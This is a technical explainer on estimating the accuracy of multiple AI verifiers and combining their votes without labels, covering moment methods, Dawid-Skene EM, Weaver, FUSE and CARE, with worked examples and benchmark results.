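Each covariance is proportional to the product of two verifiers' values of 2*p* − 1, so reversing the sign of every 2*p* − 1 changes no covariance. Three verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same covariances as three with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

The third moment doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Reversing all three accuracies reverses the sign of their product, but reversing *b* as well restores the sign of the moment. If 70% of the responses were correct and the verifiers were nearly always wrong, all eight counts in the table would be exactly the same. More data can't help, since the two cases differ only in which group of responses is called "correct".

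Jaffe and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance, and choose the solution consistent with that assumption. If the assumption is false, every pseudo-label is reversed and training rewards the wrong responses. Lee and colleagues also drop verifiers whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half. This removes the few bad verifiers from a good panel, but would remove the good ones if most of the panel were bad.

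A few ground-truth labels are a much safer way to choose between the two solutions. Verifier 1 is right on 90% of responses in one solution and 10% in the other, so ten labelled responses would almost certainly show which is correct.

### From accuracies to a probability for each response

Bayes' rule now turns a response's votes into a probability that it is correct. The starting odds are 0.3 to 0.7, from the base rate. Each vote to accept multiplies the odds by ψ/(1 − η), and each vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − ψ)/η. In the example, a vote to accept from verifier 1 multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote to reject divides them by 9. The corresponding factors are 4 for verifier 2 and 7/3 for verifier 3.

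For a response with the votes accept, accept, reject:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 9 \times 4 \times \frac{3}{7} = 6.61, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{6.61}{7.61} = 0.87$$

For reject, accept, accept:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times \frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times \frac{7}{3} = 0.44, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{0.44}{1.44} = 0.31$$

A plain majority vote accepts both responses. The difference comes from which verifier dissents, and from the low base rate.

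Jaffe and colleagues choose the label that makes the votes most probable, which ignores the base rate and amounts to starting from even odds. If the verifiers vote reject, accept, accept, the odds that the response is correct are then 28/27, so the rule labels it correct. Parisi and colleagues' simpler rule, which weights votes in proportion to 2*p* − 1, also accepts the response, because the two accepting verifiers' weights of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to more than the rejecting verifier's 0.8. This rule is an approximation for verifiers close to chance, and it gives too little weight to a verifier that is much better than the rest. Jaffe and colleagues compared the two rules on a task of separating gamma rays from background noise, with ten classifiers and 30 repetitions. Using the full sensitivities and specificities instead of the simpler weights raised balanced accuracy in every repetition,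 by about 2% on average.

Votes to accept and reject needn't carry equal weight. Take a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5, a common enough type. When it accepts a response, the odds not quite double (0.95/0.5 = 1.9). When it rejects one, they fall to a tenth (0.05/0.5). A single weight per verifier can't express this without an added constant. (Jaffe and colleagues' formula has one. The version in FUSE's appendix prints the constant in place of the weight as well, so any verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity would have no influence at all.)

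Multiplying the odds once per verifier assumes that all the verifiers are jointly independent given correctness, which is a strong assumption for 33 verifiers. Lee and colleagues instead compute a probability from each of the 5,456 possible groups of three verifiers and average the results. The average is more conservative because each probability uses only three votes.

### Dawid and Skene's method

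The moment formulas use only averages of products of two or three votes. Dawid and Skene's older method looks for the accuracies and base rate that make the whole table of votes most probable. It does this by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the accuracies:

1. Give every response a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the labels as true, and count each verifier's sensitivity and specificity and the base rate.
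3. Use those numbers and Bayes' rule to compute a new probability of correctness for every response.
4. Return to step 2, counting a response with probability 0.63 as 0.63 of a correct response and 0.37 of a wrong one. Stop when the numbers settle.

In the example, the majority vote accepts 34% of responses. Treating that vote as correct gives the three verifiers estimated sensitivities of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.78, while their true sensitivities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The estimates for the two weaker verifiers are too high because each one's own vote helps form the majority it is compared with. The estimate for the best verifier is too low because it is counted as wrong when the other two outvote it.

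Later rounds slowly correct this. The probability for the votes reject, accept, accept starts at 1 because the majority accepts. It drops to 0.63, 0.55 and 0.51 in the first three rounds and eventually approaches 0.31.

Each round of EM makes the votes more probable, but the starting point matters because EM may stop at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) start from a moment-based estimate, refine it with EM, and prove that the result converges at the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. Parisi and colleagues tested 33 classifiers on 17 real datasets. On every dataset, starting EM from their weighted vote gave a median balanced accuracy at least as high as starting from the majority vote. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth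 from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) also prove an optimal rate for a version of EM, but they find both advantages and pitfalls when comparing it with majority voting.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) is a quicker variant that gives each response a definite label in every round instead of a probability. It also begins with a majority vote, and it is guaranteed to converge quickly only if it starts near a local maximum.

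Dawid and Skene's model also works for judges that grade on more than two levels. Each judge then has a table of the probability of every answer given every true label, as *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013) sets out. More levels mean more numbers to estimate from the same responses. In every version, the likelihood is based on the assumptions that all the verifiers are jointly independent given the true label and that each verifier's reliability is the same across all the responses in the pool.

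### Weaver's matrix objective

Weaver also matches moments, but it takes the base rate from its labelled 1% of the data, so it doesn't need the third moment. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate the remaining parameters in four steps.

They first record how often each pair of verifiers casts each pair of votes. For verifiers 1 and 2 in the example, with rejection listed before acceptance, the frequencies form the block

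$$O_{12} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.51 & 0.15 \\ 0.11 & 0.23 \end{bmatrix}$$

For instance, the two verifiers both reject the same 51% of responses. Stacking the blocks for all pairs gives a large matrix *O*, with each verifier's rejection and acceptance rates on the diagonal.

Next they write down what the frequencies would be if the accuracies were known. Each verifier has a small table of the probability of each vote, with one column for wrong responses and one for correct ones. The tables for verifiers 1 and 2, and the matrix *P* of the shares of wrong and correct responses, are

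$$M_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}, \quad M_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Under conditional independence, *O*₁₂ = *M*₁*PM*₂ᵀ. The top left entry is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51, as observed.

They then stack the tables into one matrix *M* and choose it to minimise the total squared mismatch:

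$$\left\| O_{\text{off-diag}} - (MPM^T)_{\text{off-diag}} \right\|^2 + \left\| \text{diag}(O) - MP\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

The left-hand term compares the predicted and observed frequencies for pairs of different verifiers. The right-hand term compares each verifier's predicted and observed rates of rejecting and accepting, and it holds whether or not the verifiers are independent. Gradient descent finds the minimum. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs to fit and 66 accuracies to estimate. (The paper's appendix misprints the equation for pairs, so the main text is the version to follow.)

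Finally, Bayes' rule combines the votes as before. The estimation assumes only that the verifiers are pairwise independent, but this step assumes that they are jointly independent.

The accuracy estimates depend on the base rate being right. If the labelled questions put it at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the objective can still reach zero, because a different set of accuracies fits the pairs and the acceptance rates perfectly. The fit therefore doesn't reveal the error. Verifier 1's sensitivity comes out at 0.79 and its specificity at 0.96, and the probability for reject, accept, accept doubles from 0.31 to 0.62. An error of this size is modest, since an estimate from five random MATH-500 problems has a standard error of about 14 points. With three or more verifiers, it would be sensible to compute the third moment anyway and check whether it implies a similar base rate.

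Fixing the base rate reduces the mirror-image problem but doesn't eliminate it. At a base rate of 0.3, the reversed solution in the example would give verifier 1 a sensitivity of −0.22, which is impossible. But three weak verifiers, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, have a valid mirror image with a sensitivity of 0.32 and a specificity of 0.48. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore treat removing bad verifiers as essential to getting a unique answer. The third moment would also help here, since its sign shows which solution is right whenever the known base rate isn't one half.

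### How many responses it takes

The counts in the example were free of noise. For real samples, Parisi and colleagues give the variance of each covariance estimate. For *n* responses it is approximately

$$\frac{(1 - \mu_i^2)(1 - \mu_j^2) + q(4\mu_i\mu_j - q)}{n}$$

where *q* is the true covariance. In the example, the standard errors of all three covariances and of the third moment are about 0.9/√*n*.

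| Responses | Standard error | Smallest covariance (0.202) | Third moment (0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | barely usable | nearly useless |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | fair | rough |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | good | good |

Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and *b* halve when the number of responses quadruples. They point out that no method's estimate of *b* could improve faster, since even counting true labels has an error of the same order. Adding verifiers also reduces the error, because each one adds pairs and triples to average over.

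The formula assumes independent draws from one population. A hundred responses to each of a hundred problems aren't 10,000 independent draws if the policy nearly always solves some of the problems and nearly always fails others. The precision may then be closer to that of a few hundred independent responses.

So a trainer has to choose between estimating the accuracies for each prompt, with few responses, and pooling prompts on which the verifiers may not be equally reliable. FUSE can do either. As a compromise, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the true labels to group problems by difficulty and fitted Weaver separately to each group. For responses from a 70-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 85.8% with one group to 79.3% with five. For an 8-billion-parameter model, whose verifiers were more erratic, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.8% when they combined grouping with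 a search for better thresholds. Pooling looks like the better default, at least when the verifiers are fairly steady.

### When verifiers hardly ever disagree

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when nearly all the responses are correct, because 1 − *b*² is then close to zero and so is every covariance. Estimating the smallest covariance in the example to within 10% takes about 2,200 responses at a base rate of 0.3 and about 165,000 at a base rate of 0.98. At 0.98, the formula for specificity also multiplies any error in *v* by 3.5, because ½√((1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*)) = ½√(1.96/0.04) = 3.5. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where the base rate rises if training works. On prompts that the policy almost never solves, the covariances are also close to zero, but there the formula for sensitivity magnifies the error in *v*.

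Verifiers that agree because they are copies of one another cause a worse failure. Suppose one verifier flips a coin for each response and the other two repeat its vote. Every average vote is 0, every covariance is 1 and the third moment is 0. The formulas then give *v* = 1 and *b* = 0, so every verifier gets an estimated sensitivity and specificity of ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1, although the true values are ½. Collecting more responses makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

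Real verifiers' judgments are partly dependent on one another, which makes the plain methods less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested these methods on Weaver's data, with five benchmarks and two generating models. When used to pick the best of 100 responses, Jaffe and colleagues' moment method was less accurate than averaging the verifiers' scores in seven of the ten settings, and Dawid and Skene's method was less accurate in all ten. On MATH-500 with the smaller model, Dawid and Skene's method picked a correct response for 55% of the problems, compared with 75% for averaging and 50% for choosing at random. Averaging keeps the raw scores, which may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues attributed the moment method's failure to its independence assumptions, and found large correlations between many of the verifiers' scores even among responses that were all correct or all wrong.

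## Correcting the estimate when verifiers share mistakes

Suppose half of the policy's responses are correct. Verifiers A and B each have a balanced accuracy of 0.6, and verifier C has 0.9. A and B also share a bias: both tend to accept long responses, whether or not they are correct, and this adds 0.5 to the covariance of their votes. C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The covariances are then

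$$\text{cov}(A,B) = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.54, \qquad \text{cov}(A,C) = \text{cov}(B,C) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

The moment method gives

$$v_A^2 = v_B^2 = \frac{0.54 \times 0.16}{0.16} = 0.54, \qquad v_C^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.54} = 0.047$$

The third moment is zero, so the estimated base rate is one half, which is correct. The estimated balanced accuracies are therefore 0.87 for A and B and 0.61 for C, which reverses the true ranking.

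When A and B accept a response and C rejects it, the method estimates a 0.96 probability that the response is correct, but the true probability is 0.16. The resulting pseudo-labels are right on 69% of responses, although the method's estimates imply 89%. C's votes alone are right on 90%. The problem can't be detected from the fit, because the wrong estimates exactly reproduce the frequencies of all eight vote combinations.

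### The hidden factor need not be correctness

The moment method fits a hidden yes-or-no factor that would make the votes independent once its value is known. Treating that factor as correctness is an assumption. In the example, the factor is a mixture of length and correctness, mostly length.

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (2008), Spencer distinguishes the true class from the "latent class", which a model infers from agreement. In one of the paper's examples, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different wordings, then checked the university's records. From the answers alone, the model estimated that two of the questions missed 2.1% and 1.2% of the people with a bad grade, but the records showed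 that they missed 26.2% and 25.0%. Presumably, people who had forgotten or were hiding a bad grade gave the same wrong answer each time, so the latent class was closer to "admits to a bad grade" than to "got a bad grade".

The same thing happened with three hearing tests on 666 people. The table converts the error rates that Spencer reports into balanced accuracies.

| Hearing test | Estimated from agreement | Measured against a trusted test |
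|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63% |
| 2 | 81% | 63% |
| 3 | 79% | 61% |

Spencer also gives a condition, due to Uebersax, under which estimates based on agreement never understate a verifier's accuracy. The votes must depend on the truth only through the latent class, and each verifier must do no worse than chance at detecting that class. The wrong responses are then a mixture of the two latent classes, so a verifier's acceptance rate on them can't be below the lower of its rates for the two classes. Similarly, its acceptance rate on correct responses can't be above the higher of those rates. In the opening example, C's votes depend directly on correctness, which breaks the condition, and the method underestimates C's accuracy.

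*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives formulas for three tests from the same two-way and three-way associations and concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. That is a little harsh for mild violations. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* confirms the bias in simulations, but still considers assuming independence much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

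### Correct accuracies are not enough

Shared mistakes also distort the combined estimate, even if every verifier's accuracy is known. Suppose half the responses are correct, and four verifiers, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, always cast the same vote. They accept a response, and a fifth, independent verifier, with 0.9 for both, rejects it. Applying Bayes' rule as if all five verifiers were independent counts the four acceptances separately and gives odds of (7/3)⁴/9 = 3.3 that the response is correct, a probability of 0.77. But the four identical votes provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds are actually (7/3)/9 = 0.26, a probability of 0.21.

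Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding verifiers does not always correct for shared mistakes. In one theorem, each verifier accepts half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones. On a correct response, a large majority of the verifiers votes the same way, whether to accept or reject, while on a wrong response the votes are split more evenly. A method that uses only individual accuracies can do no better than guess the more common label, however many verifiers there are. With a large panel, a method that knows the voting pattern can use the size of the majority to tell correct responses from wrong ones almost perfectly. Another theorem proves that there is also a gap between the two kinds of method when each verifier is better than chance.

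Their remedy is to add a term for each pair of verifiers. With a vote *J* of 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the log-odds that a response is correct become

$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

If two verifiers are linked equally strongly on correct and wrong responses, their pair term is zero, but the dependence still changes the weights and the constant that a trainer should use. Setting the pair terms correctly requires knowing how verifiers behave together on correct responses and on wrong ones, which a trainer without labels does not know.

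### FUSE: choosing votes that look independent

FUSE, from Lee and colleagues, keeps the moment method but chooses the votes so that they come closer to meeting its assumption that any three verifiers are independent given correctness. For one prompt, or for a batch of prompts pooled together, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for each verifier and turn its scores into votes.
2. Compute a statistic that measures how badly the votes violate independence within triplets.
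3. Adjust the thresholds one at a time to reduce the statistic.
4. Estimate the sensitivities, specificities and base rate with the moment method, and drop verifiers that seem worse than chance.
5. Average each response's probability of being correct over all triplets of the remaining verifiers, as in the previous section.
6. Fit a logistic regression on the original scores to match these probabilities, and use its output as the combined score.

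The threshold matters in step 3 because shared mistakes may occur only in part of the score range. If two reward models both score long, wrong responses at about 0.6, both accept them at a threshold of 0.5, but raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the shared mistake because both then reject them.

The statistic comes from dividing a third moment by a covariance. If the triplet assumption holds, then for verifiers *i*, *j* and *k*

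$$\frac{T_{ijk}}{\text{cov}(f_i, f_j)} = -2b\,(2p_k - 1)$$

The right-hand side depends on *k* but not on the other two verifiers. For each verifier *k*, FUSE therefore computes the ratio for every pair it can combine with *k* and takes the variance of these ratios. It then sums the variances over all *k*. If the assumption holds, the total is zero apart from sampling noise.

If we add a fourth verifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.8 to the previous section's three, at a base rate of 0.3, its ratio with every pair should be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If verifiers 1 and 2 share a bias that adds 0.2 to their covariance, equally on correct and wrong responses, the ratio with that pair drops to 0.32 and the other two remain at 0.48. The variance of the three ratios is then no longer zero, so the statistic detects the bias.

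The regression in step 6 chooses its parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_i (2\hat{p}_i - 1)\,\hat{f}_\theta(V_i)$$

where *p̂* is the averaged probability for response *i*, *V* is its list of raw scores and *f̂* is the regression's verdict, +1 or −1. A response with a probability of 0.97 adds 0.94 to the total if the regression accepts it and subtracts 0.94 otherwise, while a response at 0.5 counts for nothing. Lee and colleagues note that one could use the probabilities directly, but fitting a regression acts as a form of regularisation and can take in other information about the response.

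Averaging over triplets reduces the effect of shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate it. If 11 of 33 verifiers share a bias, about a quarter of the triplets contain at least two of them and count the same evidence twice. Still, the procedure picks correct responses about as often as Weaver does, without the labels Weaver uses.

### What FUSE's statistic misses

A large value shows that the triplet assumption is false, but a value of zero doesn't show that it is true. Three verifiers give only one ratio, so there is nothing to compare it with. The statistic can also fail when the base rate is one half. In the opening example, every third moment is zero however many independent verifiers are added, so all the ratios are zero and so is the statistic.

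Covariances alone would have been enough to detect that case. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) compares the solutions from different trios among four classifiers, which should agree if the classifiers' errors are unrelated. If the opening example also had an independent verifier D with a balanced accuracy of 0.8, the estimate of C's balanced accuracy would be 0.61 from the trio A, B, C but 0.90 from the trio A, C, D. A trainer should run this check alongside FUSE's statistic.

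The threshold search partly fits noise, because third moments estimated from only 100 responses are very noisy. It can also push the statistic towards zero by choosing thresholds so extreme that the votes hardly vary, since the third moments then vanish while FUSE keeps the denominators above a small positive number. Implementations should therefore limit how lopsided the votes can become.

A bias shared by the whole panel is the most serious case. Suppose every verifier responds to length, not correctness. The previous section's table of 10,000 responses could then describe a policy with 30% long responses and verifiers that detect length with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All the formulas hold with "long" in place of "correct", so the statistic is zero for any number of such verifiers. FUSE would give long responses high probabilities of being correct.

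The bias can also pass when the verifiers do respond to correctness. Let verifier *i*'s average vote respond to correctness with strength *a*ᵢ and to length with strength *c*ᵢ, where length is unrelated to correctness and the votes are independent once both are known. Write *V* for the variance of each factor and *W* for its third moment. Then

$$\text{cov}(f_i,f_j) = a_i a_j V_Y + c_i c_j V_L, \qquad T_{ijk} = a_i a_j a_k W_Y + c_i c_j c_k W_L$$

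If each verifier's length bias is the same multiple *r* of its response to correctness, so that *c*ᵢ = *ra*ᵢ, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{T_{ijk}}{\text{cov}(f_i,f_j)} = a_k\,\frac{W_Y + r^3 W_L}{V_Y + r^2 V_L}$$

This is the same for every pair, so the statistic is exactly zero. The statistic can detect that some verifiers share more of a bias than others, but not one they all share in proportion.

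For example, suppose half the responses are correct, half are long, and every verifier has a strength of 0.4 on both correctness and length. Each verifier accepts 90% of the correct long responses, 50% of the correct short ones, 50% of the wrong long ones and 10% of the wrong short ones. Its true balanced accuracy is 0.70, but the moment method estimates 0.78. Adding more of these verifiers can't raise the share of correct labels above 75%, because they accept correct short responses and wrong long ones at the same rate.

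### CARE: modelling the bias as a second factor

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) includes the verifiers' shared biases in its model. The verifiers' scores depend on a hidden quality factor *Q* and on one or more hidden confounders *C*, such as length or style. Some pairs of verifiers may also be directly linked.

CARE starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, Θ. An entry of Θ near zero means that two verifiers' scores are unrelated once all the other scores are held fixed. CARE splits the matrix into two parts, Θ ≈ *S* − *L*, by minimising

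$$\frac{1}{2}\|\hat{\Theta} - (S - L)\|_F^2 + \gamma\left(\|S\|_1 + \tau\|L\|_*\right)$$

The penalty on *S* makes most of its entries zero, leaving a few direct links between pairs of verifiers. The penalty on *L* favours a matrix that a few hidden factors can explain.

For continuous scores, CARE-SVD extracts the main directions of *L* and treats the strongest as the quality factor. It then weights each verifier by its loading on that factor, meaning how closely the verifier's scores follow it.

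CARE-Tensor is for cases where quality is either good or bad. It uses *S* to divide the verifiers into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups. It then uses the third moments across the groups to estimate four average score profiles, one for each combination of good or bad quality with the confounder present or absent. CARE-Tensor labels the two profiles that score highest along the main direction of *L* as good, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a response belongs to either. In a simulation, dividing the verifiers at random instead increased the error in the profiles more than tenfold.

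*L* does not determine the factors. Suppose one verifier has loadings of 0.6 on quality and 0 on length, and another has 0.4 and 0.3. The factors contribute 0.6 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.24 to their covariance. Rotating both pairs of loadings by a quarter turn gives (0, 0.6) and (−0.3, 0.4). The contribution is still 0.24, but the first verifier now responds only to length.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable from *L* if they are independent, differ in strength, and have orthogonal loadings across the verifiers. The loadings are orthogonal if, for example, each verifier responds to only one factor. Even then, *L* determines the factors only up to order and sign, so it can't be used alone to tell which factor is quality. For CARE-Tensor, the three groups must be independent given quality and the confounder, and the four profiles must be distinct enough to separate.

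These conditions are hard to meet because a typical judge responds to both correctness and length, so its loadings will rarely be orthogonal. A small departure from orthogonality changes the factors that CARE-SVD recovers only slightly, but the error grows as the factors become closer in strength.

CARE-SVD also assumes that the strongest factor is the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor with a small set of human ratings instead, or preferring one that affects most of the verifiers about equally. The second option wouldn't help against a bias that affects the whole panel.

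### CARE's results

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on twelve datasets with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of the six datasets of numerical ratings. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one dataset. On that dataset, the reduction relative to plain averaging was 9%. The paper also gives an overall improvement of 17.4% over averaging, but this figure adds up errors on different scales, so a dataset scored out of 100 dominates it. Averaging the percentage improvements on the six datasets gives about 15%.

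The other six datasets have two possible answers, such as which of two responses people preferred. The table shows accuracy.

| Dataset | Averaging | Dawid and Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
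| SHP | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat averaging on all six, while CARE-SVD lost to it on three, so CARE-Tensor looks like the safer choice for votes.

These results depend on some labels. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data and chose the penalties that performed best on it, which requires 750 labels for a dataset of 5,000 examples. Also, most of the datasets concern preference, toxicity or writing quality, not whether a solution is right.

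The test that came closest to measuring correctness used answers that contained only a phrase such as "Thought process:" and no solution. Judges often accepted these answers even though they could see the reference answer. A majority vote accepted 67% of the "Thought process:" answers, while CARE-Tensor accepted none. For "Solution" answers, CARE-Tensor reduced the acceptance rate only from 56% to 37%.

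In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added two human raters and two simple programs, one of which scored responses by length, to a panel of ten language models. CARE-SVD found a separate length factor, on which the length-scoring program had a loading of 0.74 and the humans had loadings below 0.1. This is good evidence that CARE-SVD can isolate a bias concentrated in a few verifiers. But the humans had loadings of only 0.34 on the supposed quality factor, compared with 0.80 for Mistral-7B. Noise in individual human ratings may explain some of the gap, but the factor may also partly capture whatever the language models have in common.

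Zhao and colleagues simulated a case where the strongest factor wasn't quality. They used three groups of 12 scores. In each group, three scores depended on quality alone, eight on the confounder alone and one on both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but they gave it the correct groups and used a small labelled set to decide which profiles meant good quality.

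### What votes alone cannot settle

In any model with two hidden factors, swapping the names "correct" and "long" doesn't change the probability of any combination of votes, so it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which name belongs to which factor.

The opening example, with verifier D added, makes this concrete. Two explanations fit the votes of A, B, C and D, with these balanced accuracies:

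| Explanation | A | B | C | D | Verifiers sharing a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 | C and D |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for each of the 16 vote combinations. Comparing trios of verifiers shows that something is wrong, but not which pair to distrust. When A and B accept a response and C and D reject it, the probability that it is correct is about 5% under explanation 1 and 96% under explanation 2. On 21% of responses, one of these pairs accepts and the other rejects.

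A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem, because adding dependence terms can leave more unknowns than the data can determine (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). With three verifiers, a separate term for each pair on correct and on wrong responses raises the number of unknowns from 7 to 13, while the votes still supply only 7 independent values. The four-verifier example still has two solutions, even though each explanation has 11 unknowns and the votes supply 15 values.

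Outside assumptions can help us choose between the two explanations. If a fifth verifier's mistakes are unrelated to A's and B's, explanation 1 needs a shared bias in only one pair, while explanation 2 may need one among C, D and the fifth verifier. A preference for few links, like CARE's, would then favour explanation 1. That choice would be wrong if C, D and the fifth verifier learned the same misconception from similar training data. Knowledge of how the verifiers work is a better basis for choosing. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using such knowledge to specify in advance which tests depend on each other.

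Labels are more reliable than either. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises work by Albert and Dodd, who found that accuracy estimates depend heavily on the assumed links between tests, and that the data can rarely show which links are right. When even a small percentage of cases had trusted results, the choice of links had little effect on the estimates. A trainer can use fewer labels by choosing responses on which the explanations disagree. In the four-verifier example, labelling five responses on which A and B gave one verdict and C and D gave the other would almost certainly show which explanation is right.

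Some labels should also go to responses that every verifier accepts. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes false consensus, in which all the judges accept the same false claim. A system that escalates cases only when judges disagree never flags such a claim, because the votes look the same as those for an easy, correct response.

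## Checking the combined score before training

A trainer can test the combined score before starting reinforcement learning. The test that takes the fewest resources is best-of-N selection. The policy answers each question N times, and the trainer ranks the responses by score and checks whether the top one is correct. For questions with short answers, this requires one reference answer per question.

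The result can be compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of a randomly picked response, which is the policy's ordinary accuracy. The ceiling is the share of questions with at least one correct response among the N, because a perfect selector would always find it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the distance between a method's result and the ceiling the generation-verification gap.

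The ceiling can mislead on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, which has four options per question, Llama 3.1 8B is right 28% of the time, barely better than guessing. But with 100 responses per question, its ceiling is 95%, while the much stronger Llama 3.3 70B has a ceiling of 81%. The weaker model spreads its guesses over all four options, so at least one guess is nearly always right. Many of the responses that reach the right answer presumably contain bad reasoning, and a verifier scores lower on the test for rejecting them.

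### Weaver's selection results

Weaver, first released in June 2025, combined 33 verifiers to choose among 100 responses that the 70-billion-parameter Llama generated for each question. MMLU College is the college-level part of a broad multiple-choice test.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
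| Majority of 100 responses | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 66.4% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

On average, Weaver covers about three quarters of the distance from floor to ceiling, and majority voting covers about a sixth.

The current version of the paper labels its GPQA column "GPQA Diamond", a subset of 198 questions, and gives Weaver 72.1%, which raises its average to 87.7%. But Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's published code and found that the other figures in the column are for the full set of 646 questions, where Weaver scores 66.4%. It scores 64.1% on the Diamond subset. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' blog post has a third set of Diamond figures, with majority voting at 45.5%, and their conference abstract gives Weaver's average as 86.2%. This lower average is safer to quote. It puts Weaver half a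 point behind OpenAI's o3-mini, which averaged 86.7% with one response per question, instead of one point ahead.

Weaver did less well with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and verifiers of similar size. It averaged 70.0% against a ceiling of 97.4%, closing less than half of the gap. It also did poorly on problems from AIMO, a mathematics competition, because few of the responses were correct. On 72% of those problems, fewer than a tenth of the smaller model's responses were correct. This is a bad sign for training, since a policy has the most to learn from problems it rarely solves.

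### A small copy of the panel

Running 33 verifiers on every response takes a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning needs far more scores than selection does. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small 396-million-parameter model that takes a question and response together and predicts the probability Weaver would assign. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

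On GPQA, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. That figure slightly overstates its performance, because picking a response at random would keep about 60%. The small model kept roughly 95% of Weaver's gain over random picking, which is still a good result.

The full panel needs 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for the 100 responses to one question, and the figure given for the small model is 1.01. That is a saving of 97%, whereas the abstract reports 99.97%. Both percentages can be right if the 1.01 includes generating the responses, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the small model itself uses 0.57% as much compute as generation. The small model fits on one GPU, whereas each 70-billion-parameter verifier took a machine with eight.

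However, the copy learns Weaver's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Lee and colleagues also note that a fixed copy can fail on responses unlike those in its training data. A policy in training keeps producing such responses, so a trainer would have to keep retraining the copy on new verdicts from the full panel.

### FUSE against methods with labels

Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on Weaver's data. FUSE used no labels, while Weaver and logistic regression each had labels for 5% of the questions. For MATH-500, that is 25 questions and 2,500 labelled responses. "Averaging" is the plain mean of the verifiers' rescaled scores.

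| Model and benchmark | Single response | Averaging | FUSE | Weaver | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, GPQA | 42.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| 70B, MATH-500 | 78.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| 70B, MMLU College | 82.6% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 93.1% |
| 70B, MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 87.0% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
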